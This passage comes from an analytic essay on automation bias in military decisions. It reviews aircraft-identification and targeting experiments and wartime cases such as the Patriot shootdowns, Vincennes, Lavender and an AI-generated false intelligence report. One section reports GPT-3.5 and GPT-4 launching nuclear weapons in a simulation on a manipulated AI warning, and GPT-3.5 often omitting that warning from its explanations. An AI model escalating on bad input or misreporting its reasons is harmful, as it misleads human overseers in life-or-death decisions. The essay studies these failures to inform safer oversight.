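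*Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* (Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey, 2021) reports that people found a target faster and more accurately when they had reason to expect it in a particular place. Under high time pressure, they uncovered less of the image when it contained no target. A correct expectation therefore helps a hurried person, but a wrong one leads them to do their limited searching in the wrong place. The US Navy tests found that tight time and ambiguous information increased confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that fits existing beliefs. The crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* believed they were under attack when they shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

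### Unequal blame

Let *M* be the blame an officer expects for failing to report a real attack and *F* the blame for reporting a false one. An officer who cares only about avoiding blame would report an alarm whenever the chance that it is real is above *F*/(*F* + *M*). If the blame is equal, the threshold is 50 percent. If a missed attack would bring 20 times as much blame, the threshold is one in 21, or about 5 percent, and the officer would report an alarm that had only a 9 percent chance of being real. After a run of embarrassing false alarms, the same officer may expect more blame for a false report than for a missed attack, and may withhold an alarm that is probably real.

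A low threshold for reporting an attack is not automation bias, since missing an attack may be worse than reporting a false one. But the choice that exposes an officer to less blame can be the one that does more harm. An officer who forwards the computer's false alarm can point to the procedure, even if the alarm starts a war, while one who wrongly overrides the computer has to answer for it alone. This gives officers a reason to agree with the computer whether or not it raises an alarm. Cummings (2006), thinking mainly of military systems, warned in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* that decision-support systems are particularly prone to ethical problems of this sort.

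Holding people accountable for mistakes can also reduce reliance. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five experiments in which 3,132 people were asked difficult questions and could decline to answer. When people had access to AI advice, which was deliberately wrong, they almost never declined. They were right about a third as often as people without the advice, and nearly twice as confident. Rewards for accuracy and penalties for errors made them follow the advice less and decline more often, though they still declined far less often than people without AI.

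That result is worrying because "we don't know yet" may be the most valuable report a warning officer can make. However, the experiments used quiz questions, so they do not test how people behave when a missed attack and a false alarm bring different amounts of blame, or when superiors punish someone for declining to answer.

### Slovic and Lin's argument about leaders

The people in these experiments resemble the officer more than the president who eventually receives the officer's report. The psychologist Paul Slovic and the security scholar Herbert Lin focus on the president. In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (2026), they argue that existing AI systems could help cause a nuclear war without launching a weapon or recommending a strike. They expect AI to amplify leaders' existing blind spots, speed up escalation spirals and overwhelm decision-makers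 with information.

Slovic calls one such blind spot psychic numbing. People's feeling for victims does not grow in proportion to the number of victims, so a plan that would kill a million people may feel hardly worse than one that would kill a hundred thousand. A leader might correct for this by stopping to think, but a stream of machine-written updates and options that need answers before the enemy acts leaves less opportunity to do so. If the other government uses similar tools, its faster responses shorten the time further, and both sides may speed up without choosing to.

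Yarhi-Milo (2026), in *What Happens When AI Is the President's Advisor?*, makes the related argument that AI may return leaders' own assumptions to them "with the authority of objective analysis". Human advisers have long done this too, but AI adds the danger that leaders may mistake output that matches their own views for an independent opinion.

The experiments support some parts of Slovic and Lin's argument better than others. Swaroop and colleagues' second experiment fits the claim that speed makes people accept bad advice, but Rieger and Manzey's results and the unchanged 7 percent in the pathology study fit it less well. Earlier studies in which people accepted advice selectively give some support to the claim about existing biases. None of these participants was deciding whether to kill anyone, so the experiments don't test whether AI worsens psychic numbing. They also don't show that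 AI makes hurried decisions worse on balance. In two of the studies, hurried people did better with advice than without it, and a leader could in principle use AI to find the weak points in the case for a strike. Slovic and Lin describe a plausible way that disaster could happen, but nobody has measured how likely it is.

### From the laboratory to a real crisis

Some differences between the laboratory and a warning centre suggest that the experiments are too pessimistic about officers. Swaroop and colleagues recruited members of the public online, paid them seven dollars and offered the best performer in each group a three-dollar bonus. An officer has years of training and far stronger reasons to be careful. Experience reduced reliance on the AI in the pathology study but did not eliminate the errors.

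Other differences point the opposite way. The puzzle AI gave inferior or wrong advice 40 percent of the time, so participants had many chances to learn that it was fallible, while an officer may never have seen the warning computer fail. The puzzles also displayed everything needed to check the answer, whereas an officer may have to telephone another station and wait. Ethics committees would not let researchers make volunteers believe that their families were about to die. Even tiredness received little study for a long time. Reichenbach and Manzey (2011) noted in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids in States of Sleep Loss* that researchers had rarely asked whether an operator's condition changes the effects of automation.

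The comparisons within each experiment are therefore more useful than the percentages, which it would be a mistake to apply to a nuclear alert. If hurried people solving puzzles copy advice more when they see it first, operators in a warning centre may well do the same, and a military exercise with real operators could test this.

In both of Swaroop and colleagues' experiments, people who over-relied on the AI in the first half usually did so again in the second, but personality questionnaires predicted this only weakly. Even under time pressure, the less reliant half of participants scored higher than either the AI alone or people without advice, while the more reliant half did not beat the AI. If these differences carry over to military crises, the outcome of an alert could depend a good deal on who is on shift.

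## Experiments with soldiers, cadets and the public

Most experiments on machine advice so far have tested students, doctors and online volunteers. Military personnel may respond differently, which matters if the outcome of an alert depends on who is on shift. Their training teaches them to act fast and follow procedure, which might make them defer to a machine, but it also teaches them that misidentifying a target can kill civilians or comrades, which might make them more cautious. Researchers have only recently begun to test this, and their results seem to conflict. Some participants followed a machine's wrong answers, while others ignored the machine or were reluctant to act on its recommendations.

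### Identifying aircraft with advice

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) ran the largest of these experiments. They surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 from each of nine countries, including the United States, Britain, Sweden, China, Russia and Japan. Each participant had to decide whether an aircraft on the screen belonged to their own country's armed forces or to an adversary's. They could tell from the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. They practised on five aircraft without a time limit and learned after each one whether they had been right.

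Participants then completed ten test rounds, in which they saw only part of the aircraft and had either 7 or 10 seconds to identify it. After they answered, an adviser usually gave its own identification, and they could keep their answer or switch. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested, and whether its advice was right. In about one round in nine, participants received no advice and their first answer stood.

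The same task can show both over-reliance and under-reliance on an algorithm. Suppose a participant thinks an aircraft is friendly and the algorithm identifies it as an enemy. If the participant switches and the aircraft is friendly, they have made a commission error. If they keep their first answer and the aircraft is an enemy, they have rejected correct advice.

Participants switched in 23 percent of the rounds in which they received advice. Horowitz and Kahn expected switching to depend on people's background in AI. They predicted that people with none would distrust AI, people with a little would rely on it too much, and people with a lot would rely on it about as much as they should. This prediction follows the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. To measure background, they combined a two-question quiz with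 questions about how much people had heard about AI, whether they had used it and whether they could program.

The results followed the predicted curve. When the adviser was an algorithm, the estimated chance of switching was 20 percent for people with the least AI background, peaked at 25 percent for people with an intermediate amount, and fell to 16 percent for those with the most. Familiarity, meaning how much people had heard or read about AI, had a larger effect than the other parts of the index. As familiarity increased, the chance of switching rose from 19 to 29 percent, then fell to 22 percent.

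The curve measures reliance, not over-reliance, because it counts switches to both right and wrong answers. By itself, it cannot show whether the people at 25 percent relied on the algorithm too much or those at 16 percent relied on it too little. Horowitz and Kahn have some separate evidence that knowledge helped. Among participants who had done badly in practice and had little AI background, only about half of the switches between right and wrong answers went from wrong to right. The share rose to nearly 70 percent among those with the most AI background.

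The downward part of the curve also depends on relatively few people. Three-quarters of participants scored below about 0.31 on an index from 0 to 1, and only 25 answered both quiz questions correctly. The fall in reliance among experts is therefore less certain than the rise among beginners.

Participants who had got every practice round wrong switched on an algorithm's advice more than 25 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for those with perfect practice scores. This is sensible, since people who cannot identify aircraft have more to gain from advice. Participants also seem to have held humans and algorithms to different standards. When the adviser was well tested, they switched most often for a human, but when it was still being tested, they switched more often for an algorithm.

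### How cadets compared with the public

Horowitz and Kahn argued that the public could stand in for the military in this task, because fairly junior personnel identify aircraft and there was no reason to expect them to do it differently from the public. A later comparison casts doubt on that. In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared them with 702 participants in the original 2022 survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Their main comparison covered only the AI's advice in the easier rounds, where a careful look at the aircraft was enough to show whether the advice was right.

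| | West Point cadets | Similar members of the public |
|---|---|---|
| Trials analysed | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong advice, share of all trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Rejected correct advice, share of all trials | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Followed wrong advice, share of trials with wrong advice (adjusted) | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The 3.9 and 9.0 percent figures understate how harmful wrong advice was, because they are based on all the trials analysed, including the roughly half in which the advice was correct. The last row counts only trials with wrong advice and adjusts for practice scores, age, sex, AI background and trust in AI. On that basis, the cadets followed wrong advice about one time in 12 and the public more than one time in six. The cadets' rate is uncertain because they made only 20 such errors. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 4.4 to 12.1 percent for the cadets and from 15.0 to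 21.3 percent for the public.

The figures of about 45 percent for rejecting correct advice probably overstate algorithm aversion, which Kahn and colleagues conclude was much more common than automation bias in both groups. They describe selecting trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. Since the advice was right or wrong at random, only about half of the trials with AI advice should have qualified. But the number they analysed for the cadets almost exactly matches the total number of trials with AI advice, which would have been about 519 (236 cadets with five easier rounds each, and AI advice in 44 percent of rounds). The figures for the public match in the same way.

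The analysis therefore seems to include trials in which the participant was right and the AI agreed, so there was no reason to switch. If the cadets were as accurate in these rounds as in practice, when they got 77 percent right, about 200 of their 229 apparent rejections were cases of agreement. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in a first answer. The experiment is much better evidence that cadets resisted wrong advice than that they refused good advice.

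The reason the cadets did better is less clear. They started out much better at identifying aircraft than the public, who got only 52 percent of the practice rounds right, little better than guessing. But the gap remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores. They suggest that West Point's training in military decisions and in AI may be responsible, but say their study cannot establish the cause.

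The cadets were also 72 percent male, compared with 43 percent of the public sample, which came from nine countries. AI tools became far more common in the three years between the surveys, and Kahn and colleagues accept that this explains some of the cadets' greater AI background. They argue that the comparison is still fair because identifying an aircraft by its wings does not depend on knowing about technology. Of the 529 cadets the course director emailed, 236 volunteered and completed the survey for bonus points worth 0.1 percent of the course. These volunteers may have been more conscientious than the rest.

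The cadets switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested as when it was described as still being tested, while the description made almost no difference to the public. Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' response as a sign of calibrated trust. The cadets responded reasonably to what they had read, but the adviser described as well tested was right no more often than the other one. Trust based on a claim about testing is well calibrated only if the claim is true. Officers at a warning centre are in a similar position, because they usually have to take the testers' word about the computer.

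Neither group's switching depended much on whether the adviser was an algorithm or a human. Some of the apparent automation bias in the experiment may therefore be a general willingness to take advice. If so, the errors would be no less dangerous, and replacing the machine with a human adviser who was wrong equally often might not prevent them.

### When people can see the evidence themselves

An experiment with Australian trainee officers found no sign of over-reliance. *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, describes the tests, which they ran in August and September 2024 with funding from an Australian Army research scheme. Using a computer mouse, 81 trainees at the Australian Defence Force Academy operated a simulated remote-controlled gun to protect colleagues on a reconnaissance mission. Each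 trainee watched 12 video clips of about 20 seconds. In each clip, a stranger appeared with either a weapon or a harmless object, such as a camera or phone, and the trainee decided whether to shoot. Their orders allowed them to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent.

Dobos and colleagues put labels on some of the clips like those of Athena AI, a product that draws boxes around objects in a video and names them. Some of the labels were correct and some were incorrect. The labels made no statistically significant difference to whether trainees made the right decision. Dobos and colleagues point out that both optimists and pessimists about military AI assume soldiers will pay attention to it.

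This may be because the researchers had warned the trainees that labels could be wrong, although Skitka's students followed their flight aid despite a similar warning. The tasks may explain the difference. The students were busy steering, while the trainees had only one thing to do and the evidence was already in the middle of the screen. With only 81 participants, the experiment could also have missed a modest effect.

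Relying on their own eyes did not always serve the trainees well. In one set of clips, the stranger carried either a rifle or a camera. On the usual reading of the researchers' statistical model, trainees watching the sharper footage made the right decision about 93 percent of the time when it was a rifle, but only about 29 percent of the time when it was a camera, which means they shot most of the people carrying cameras. Correct labels could have improved these decisions a great deal, but they made no significant difference. If the labels had come from a reliable system, ignoring them would have been a serious mistake.

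Participants behaved quite differently in simulated nuclear crises run for an undergraduate thesis. The student put 113 people through five confrontations between the United States and North Korea. In each one, they had 105 seconds to read 25 warning indicators, estimate the chance of a North Korean launch and decide whether to strike first. One of the more worrying indicators was a sudden near-silence in enemy communications. Some participants also received a risk assessment that they believed came from an AI trained on military data, but the student had manipulated it. After each of the first four crises, participants learned whether North Korea had launched.

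In the last crisis, the indicators suggested little danger, but the AI put the chance of a launch at 67 percent and recommended a pre-emptive strike. The AI used only the 25 indicators that participants could also read. Among people whose AI had been reliable in the earlier crises, 31.4 percent launched nuclear weapons, compared with 8.8 percent of people with no AI. In another group, whose AI had earlier given a clearly unreasonable warning, 9.1 percent launched.

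These percentages appear to represent about 11, 3 and 4 people, so a few different decisions would have changed the result considerably. About two-thirds of participants reported no relevant expertise, and only one of the five crises tested whether they would follow a bad warning. No group received the same warning from a human analyst, so participants might have followed any adviser that had been right four times. The experiment shows that automation bias can occur in a nuclear scenario, but it gives very little idea of how often trained officers would make the same mistake or how a president would act with real weapons.

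The student also ran the scenarios ten times in each condition on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now several generations old. Without the AI assessment, neither model launched in the last crisis. With an assessment from a previously reliable AI, GPT-3.5 launched nine times out of ten and GPT-4 four times. In five of GPT-3.5's nine launches, its explanation did not mention the assessment. A second model that receives the first one's output may therefore repeat its error while appearing to confirm it independently.

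The Australian trainees and the participants in the nuclear simulation could all see evidence that contradicted the machine, but the trainees' evidence was easier to judge. A trainee could see a camera in someone's hand, whereas a participant in the simulation had to weigh 25 indicators, some of them ambiguous, and had no simple way to tell whether the AI had weighed them better. The simulation's AI had also built up a record of success, while the trainees knew from the start that labels could be wrong. A warning officer is more like the simulation participants, because a radar track needs interpretation and the computer has been right for as long as the officer can remember.

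### Approving strikes and trusting machines

Researchers have also asked soldiers whether they would act on a machine's recommendation to attack. The largest study of this kind is *Black Box Warfare*, which Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky published in July 2026. In an earlier project description, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, they wrote that soldiers might defer to AI because it seems objective and efficient, or might prefer human intelligence because they worry about AI's limitations and about who would answer for its errors.

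Researchers built a replica of an AI decision-support system used in military targeting and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. They found "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion", according to the study's abstract, which appears in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Shereshevsky (2026) explains in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers rather than the AI. The difference was especially clear when a strike was likely to cause a lot of collateral damage (harm to civilians and civilian property).

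When participants received more detailed information, the difference disappeared and they were as willing to act on AI as on human intelligence. According to the abstract, features explaining the AI's recommendations also led participants to evaluate them more thoughtfully. These results are encouraging if the AI's recommendations are good, but equal willingness to act does not show that participants had become better at recognising a wrong target. In Romeo and Conti's review, greater acceptance often came without greater accuracy.

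Shereshevsky reports no evidence of automation bias, and criticises legal and ethical scholars for assuming that soldiers will approve whatever an AI recommends. He also stresses that this is a single study with clear limitations. It is still valuable evidence that such approval is not inevitable, because its participants were military personnel in a country that has used such systems in war, and it had far more of them than the other military studies.

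Surveys of American officers also suggest that their trust in AI depends on the circumstances. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, which train many future generals and admirals. Each officer read nine descriptions of an AI-enhanced technology that the army was using in a large war against a powerful enemy. Lushenko varied the technology's purpose, its precision, the degree of human control, the casualties it caused, the friendly lives it saved and the rules that governed it. The officers then rated their trust in it on a five-point scale, which Lushenko converted to a scale from 0 to 1.

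Average trust was 0.70 at the technology's highest level of precision, 0.62 at the middle level and 0.59 at the lowest. The officers trusted it more for collecting intelligence than for strikes, and more when it was not fully autonomous. International regulation also increased their trust. One officer wanted precision above 95 percent for any strike system that left no human to hold accountable.

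Lushenko (2024), in *Trust but verify*, concludes that service members can be sceptical of working alongside AI, and notes that the sample of nearly 100 officers does not represent the American armed forces. Even at the lowest level of precision, however, average trust was above the midpoint of the scale, so the officers seem to have been selective rather than hostile. The descriptions also told them how precise the technology was and what it had achieved, information that an officer in a crisis would not have.

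In November 2023, Lushenko extended the survey to nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, an American programme that trains future officers. They trusted AI more than the senior officers did. They were also more willing to work with less accurate systems, particularly when these contributed most to a mission's success. Kahn and colleagues, who found West Point cadets to be cautious, had compared them with civilians rather than senior officers. Both findings could hold if young people in military training are more careful than civilians of their own age but less careful than senior officers.

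Lushenko (2023) warned in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* that officers may approve technologies they do not trust. An officer might do so because superiors have already bought the system or because the enemy has something similar. Low trust in a survey is therefore not good evidence that officers will refuse to use a system, and it is even weaker evidence that they will notice when it is wrong.

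### Why caution is different from catching errors

The studies seem to disagree partly because they measured different things. Following a wrong identification is an error, but approving fewer strikes when an AI recommends them is not necessarily an error or a success.

| Study | What the researchers measured | What the measure can show |
|---|---|---|
| Horowitz and Kahn | Switching after advice | How much people rely on advice, whether good or bad |
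| Kahn and colleagues | Switching to a wrong answer on the AI's advice | Commission errors |
| Dobos and colleagues | Right and wrong decisions to shoot | Whether labels improve or worsen decisions |
| Student thesis | Nuclear launches with and without AI advice | Whether a bad warning changes decisions |
| *Black Box Warfare* | Approval of strikes by source of intelligence | Which source people are more willing to act on |
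| Lushenko | Ratings of trust | Which kinds of AI people say they would trust |

People can be averse to a machine and still fail to catch its errors. In a hypothetical example, officers review 100 proposed strikes, 20 of which are aimed at the wrong target. They approve 75 when they believe human analysts chose the targets, but only 60 when they believe an AI chose the same targets. Measured by approval rates, the officers are clearly reluctant to rely on AI.

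But suppose the 60 strikes include 48 of the 80 correct targets and 12 of the 20 wrong ones. The officers have approved 60 percent of each, so their caution has not helped them tell correct targets from wrong ones. If they were equally unable to tell the human analysts' targets apart, they approved 60 correct ones and 15 wrong ones. Their distrust of the AI prevented three wrong strikes only because they approved fewer strikes of both kinds. In both cases, one in five approved strikes was aimed at a wrong target.

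Other officers might approve 75 of the AI's targets, only two of them wrong. They would look more trusting in a survey but would be much better at checking. To tell these groups apart, researchers have to include recommendations they know are wrong and count how many of those each group approves.

Whether reluctance counts as algorithm aversion also depends on how accurate the AI is. Soldiers who prefer the recommendations of human intelligence officers are well calibrated if those officers choose targets more accurately than the AI, but the same preference could lead to civilian deaths if the AI is more accurate.

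The number of recommendations also matters. Shereshevsky gives the example of a human-led process that identifies 100 legitimate targets a year and an AI system that generates 50 a day. That is more than 18,000 a year, so officers who approved only a tenth of them would still authorise strikes on 18 times as many targets as the human-led process identifies. Shereshevsky worries that this could lead to enormous destruction even if every target were lawful. Cautious officers could also let through more errors in total because they would have so many more targets to review.

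Some of the remaining disagreement may come from the kind of decision being made. Approving a strike means agreeing to kill people, and the Israeli participants were most reluctant to act on AI when many civilians were at risk. Identifying an aircraft feels more like a technical judgement, even when someone else will use the answer to decide to shoot it down. In a nuclear alert, the president's decision resembles approving a strike, while the warning officer's job resembles identifying an aircraft. A president who is very reluctant to launch on a machine's recommendation might still act on a false warning because an officer had accepted it and passed it on as fact.

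Unlike Skitka's, these experiments did not test omission errors. In the aircraft task, participants who received no advice had no chance to revise their answers, so Kahn and colleagues could not measure such errors. The cadets' resistance to wrong advice is therefore little evidence of whether they would notice an attack that the computer had missed.

The experiments were also too short for much complacency to develop. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh observed complacency after about 20 minutes, but the typical cadet finished the aircraft survey in 12 minutes, and the Australian trainees watched about four minutes of video. An officer at a warning centre, by contrast, may work with the same computer for years.

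## Wartime errors involving automated advice

Wartime cases fill some of the gaps left by experiments because the operators are trained, many have used the same system for months, and a mistake can kill people on their own side. But investigators mostly study cases that went wrong, so they learn little about when crews rightly ignored a false track. They can use these cases to learn how people fail to catch a machine's error, but not to estimate how often this happens.

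A machine can be involved in a fatal error without anyone having trusted it too much. Suppose an officer at a warning centre reports an attack that isn't happening. The officer may have believed a faulty computer without checking the radar, which is automation bias. But the computer may have been right and the officer misread it. Or the computer may have been comparing signals with a list of satellite launches that nobody had updated, or superiors may have ordered the officer to pass on every alarm within 30 seconds. Each of these causes needs a different remedy, and most real cases involve more than one.

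### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is a US Army system for shooting down missiles and aircraft. Its radar tracks objects in the air, and its computer can label each one as friendly, unknown or hostile. In semi-automatic mode, the computer picks out threats and a person approves each shot, while in automatic mode the system fires unless someone stops it. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen.

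In the first days of the 2003 Iraq War, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when a Patriot crew's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars like the crew's own. The crew, who were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles, saw the track labelled as a missile and descending towards them. The aircraft had not answered the electronic signal that asks aircraft to identify themselves as friendly. According to the British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry, the crew had about a minute to decide. They fired, killing both men in the Tornado.

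The board's findings, published in 2004, help explain the decision. Patriot's criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles covered the many types in use worldwide, not just those Iraq might have, and a Tornado starting its descent could meet those criteria. The aircraft's identification equipment had probably failed. The battery lacked communications equipment that would have given it a wider picture of nearby air traffic. The crew's training had focused on generic threats rather than recognising false alarms.

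The computer had already taken the Tornado's missing reply into account when it classified the track as a missile. Anyone in the crew who treated the missing reply as further evidence against the aircraft was therefore counting it twice. This is a small example of a common-cause failure, in which one fault defeats several checks that were meant to be independent.

The F/A-18 was lost on 2 April, less than two weeks later. American investigators concluded that Patriot units had mistaken it for an Iraqi ballistic missile. By then the Army had evidence that Patriot could misidentify a friendly aircraft as a missile. In a third incident, the pilot of an American F-16 mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy missile site and fired on it, but nobody died.

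The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in 2005, as Kahn and colleagues recount in a 2024 study. It blamed a series of failures, "some human and some machine", and criticised the system's operating philosophy, procedures, displays and software. The board also noted that enemy missiles had been rare. Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles in a month when coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, or more than 4,000 for each missile.

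When friendly flights far outnumber enemy missiles, even a very accurate classifier produces a lot of false alarms. If Patriot had mistaken one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, a hypothetical rate, it would have shown crews about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones. Nearly a third of the "missiles" on their screens would have been allied aircraft. The real calculation would be more complicated, since many flights never came near a battery, but the example shows why crews needed to double-check missile labels.

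Patriot crews had several reasons to rely on the system. The Army's 2002 guidance made automatic engagement the default because there was so little time to stop a ballistic missile. Critics of the training said it emphasised "rote drills" over judgement. Patriot also had a reputation for success in the 1991 Gulf War, although analysts later disputed how many missiles it had hit. Kahn and colleagues quote a description of operators as biased toward "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question". In some of the 2003 incidents, Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the shot.

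John Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, studied Patriot crews after the shootdowns. He argued that they trusted the automation uncritically and without justification, and that when a crew lacks the training to judge the computer's output, the system is fully automatic in practice, whatever mode it is in.

That explanation fits the evidence, but in the Tornado case it fits the Army better than the crew. If the track had been a real anti-radiation missile, the crew could have died by holding fire. They had a minute to decide, with no wider air picture and no second sensor that would have settled what the track was, so a sceptical crew might well have fired too. Those who had months to check accepted very broad criteria for Iraq, made automatic firing the default and sent a battery to war without all its communications equipment. If anyone relied on Patriot more than its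 accuracy warranted, they did so mostly before the war.

### USS *Vincennes* and the correct data

Aegis, the US Navy's system for defending warships, can do nearly everything Patriot can, including firing by itself. Kahn and colleagues compare the two because the Navy organised its crews to rely more on their own judgement. Several sailors help identify each radar track, and can do so by hand even when the system is in an automatic mode. A 1991 training manual warned that the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft might well be malfunctioning.

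On 3 July 1988, the cruiser *Vincennes*, one of the first ships with the Aegis combat system, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, and *Vincennes* launched its missiles about seven minutes later. Crew members had reported that the aircraft was an Iranian fighter descending towards them.

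The Navy's inquiry used recordings from the ship's own computers and found that the aircraft had in fact been climbing and transmitting a civilian code. Kahn and colleagues go further, writing that Aegis identified it as a civilian aircraft. That may overstate what the system did, because military aircraft can also transmit civilian codes and people still had to interpret the signal. The altitude was less ambiguous, but the large screens in the combat centre did not show it, so sailors had to read it from a smaller display and keep track of whether it was rising or falling.

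Kahn and colleagues treat the case as one of bias against automation. However, their account shows only that the crew did not seem to recognise what Aegis was displaying, not that they distrusted it. Someone who misreads the altitude, or never looks at it, may still trust the computer completely, and so has not rejected correct output in the way that someone does who sees that an aircraft is climbing and decides the computer must be wrong. The distinction affects the remedy, since persuading sailors to have more faith in Aegis would not have helped anyone who already believed they were reporting its data.

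The crew had strong reasons to expect an attack. Intelligence had warned of one that weekend, and a year earlier an Iraqi jet had struck another American ship, USS *Stark*, whose captain lost his command for failing to defend the ship. Any officer who remembered this knew he could be punished for waiting too long. When officers expect more blame for missing a threat than for a false alarm, they report or shoot on weaker evidence.

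Letting Aegis decide by itself would not necessarily have saved the airliner. In automatic mode, the system fires at tracks that meet conditions set by people, and a crew expecting an attack might have set conditions that the airliner met. The Navy manual that warned of faulty identification equipment also required crews to assume an aircraft was an enemy if they were short of time and could not get the correct reply. Under that rule, a sailor who knew the equipment might be broken would still have had to treat an aircraft that did not reply, such as the Tornado, as hostile.

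### The report about a Chinese ship

During the war with Iran in spring 2026, a false intelligence report circulated in the US military stating that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship and military aircraft were already in the air when officials discovered the mistake. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the incident for CNN in September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, and quoted one source as saying the report had "almost started a war".

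An analyst at Special Operations Command had given a chatbot intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest. According to ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026), which summarises CNN's account, the system combined public information with classified intercepts from government databases and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the findings as a standard official intelligence report. Schuler (2026) observes in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* that this format apparently made the flawed analysis look like a conventional intelligence product.

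Officials found the error when they looked more closely at the report just before the planned operation. CNN's account, quoted at length in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), does not explain what made them look. The reason matters because a routine review before every raid might catch the next error, while the military could not count on one person happening to have a doubt again.

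CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. Public accounts do not establish whether the analyst read the manifest, whether the chatbot expressed any uncertainty or cited its sources, or how long commanders had the report before they acted. CNN's story relies on four anonymous sources, and neither the Pentagon nor Special Operations Command Pacific, where the original intelligence came from, responded to its questions.

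Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*, writes that the incident appears to be "a textbook example" of automation bias. This is probably right about the analyst, who seems to have passed on a serious accusation without checking it against anything else. But Keating acknowledges that outsiders don't know exactly how the analyst used the AI. If the manifest listed equipment with both civilian and nuclear uses, an analyst working without AI might have made the same mistake.

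Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who directs a wargaming programme at Stanford University, told Keating that long before AI, bad intelligence officers failed to explain how uncertain their data was or never asked where it came from. She thinks AI makes it much easier to be confident and much harder to see where the data came from.

The commanders who prepared to board the ship made a different mistake from the analyst's, if they made one at all. Officials seem to have learned that AI was involved only when they examined the report, so the commanders cannot have been over-trusting a machine when they first acted on it. They trusted a colleague's intelligence report, and such reports are meant to be relied on. The second use of AI was therefore at least as dangerous as the first. A raw chatbot answer might have prompted someone to ask for the manifest, but the claim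 reached commanders looking just like work an analyst had done by hand. Schuler adds that, according to CNN, the military and intelligence agencies have no single standard for verifying AI output.

The case also gives some support to human review of machine output, because a person found the error before anyone boarded the ship. There was time to check again because ships move slowly and boarding one takes preparation. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado did not have that time, and neither would the officer at the warning centre.

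### The dispute over Lavender

In April 2024, the Israeli outlet *+972 Magazine* reported on Lavender, software that Israeli intelligence used in Gaza to identify suspected militants. Citing six intelligence officers, it said that Lavender scored people from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants and at one point marked as many as 37,000. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each person before authorising a bombing, mainly to check that the target was a man. According to the magazine, officers did not have to examine the raw intelligence behind a name. Keating repeats its description of personnel acting as a "rubber stamp", despite evidence that Lavender was wrong as much as 10 percent of the time.

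If Lavender marked 37,000 people and was wrong about 10 percent of them, it marked up to 3,700 people wrongly. The check the officer described could have caught only the women among them. A civilian man who shared a militant's name, or had a phone that a militant used to own, would have remained marked however long the check took.

The Israeli military denied the central claims. It said that it did not use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was one, and that its information systems were tools for analysts, who had to verify each target independently. It described this system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. In December 2024, *The Washington Post* reported that senior Israeli officers had argued about the quality of intelligence from AI and whether people were scrutinising its recommendations enough. This casts some doubt on the military's account of independent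 checking, though it does not prove that officers approved targets in seconds.

Outside experts have not settled the matter either. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin doubt the early reports of approvals within seconds, and the reluctance of Israeli personnel in the *Black Box Warfare* experiments is also hard to reconcile with rubber-stamping. But the participants were not under orders to work through thousands of names during a war, so both the reluctance in the experiments and the rapid wartime approvals could be real.

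The minimum confidence score that commanders set can matter more than how carefully officers read each file. In a hypothetical example, a system with a minimum score of 90 marks 1,000 people, 30 of them civilians. If commanders lower the minimum to 70, it marks 10,000 people, 1,000 of them civilians. The software is the same and the officers may trust it as much as before, but the list now includes about 33 times as many civilians.

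Even if *+972*'s account is entirely accurate, automation bias may not be the right name for what went wrong. Officers who knew that one name in ten was wrong, and still approved killing everyone named because their superiors had decided that this error rate was acceptable, did not overestimate Lavender's accuracy. Automation bias would be a better explanation if they believed Lavender was more reliable than it was, or if they had the time and the duty to examine the intelligence but had stopped bothering. The available accounts point more towards a policy that tolerated errors than towards a lapse of attention, although the military disputes that such a policy existed.

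### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, Tomahawk missiles struck an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, during classes. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) gives the local prosecutor's final count as 156 dead, including 120 pupils. Other counts reach at least 175.

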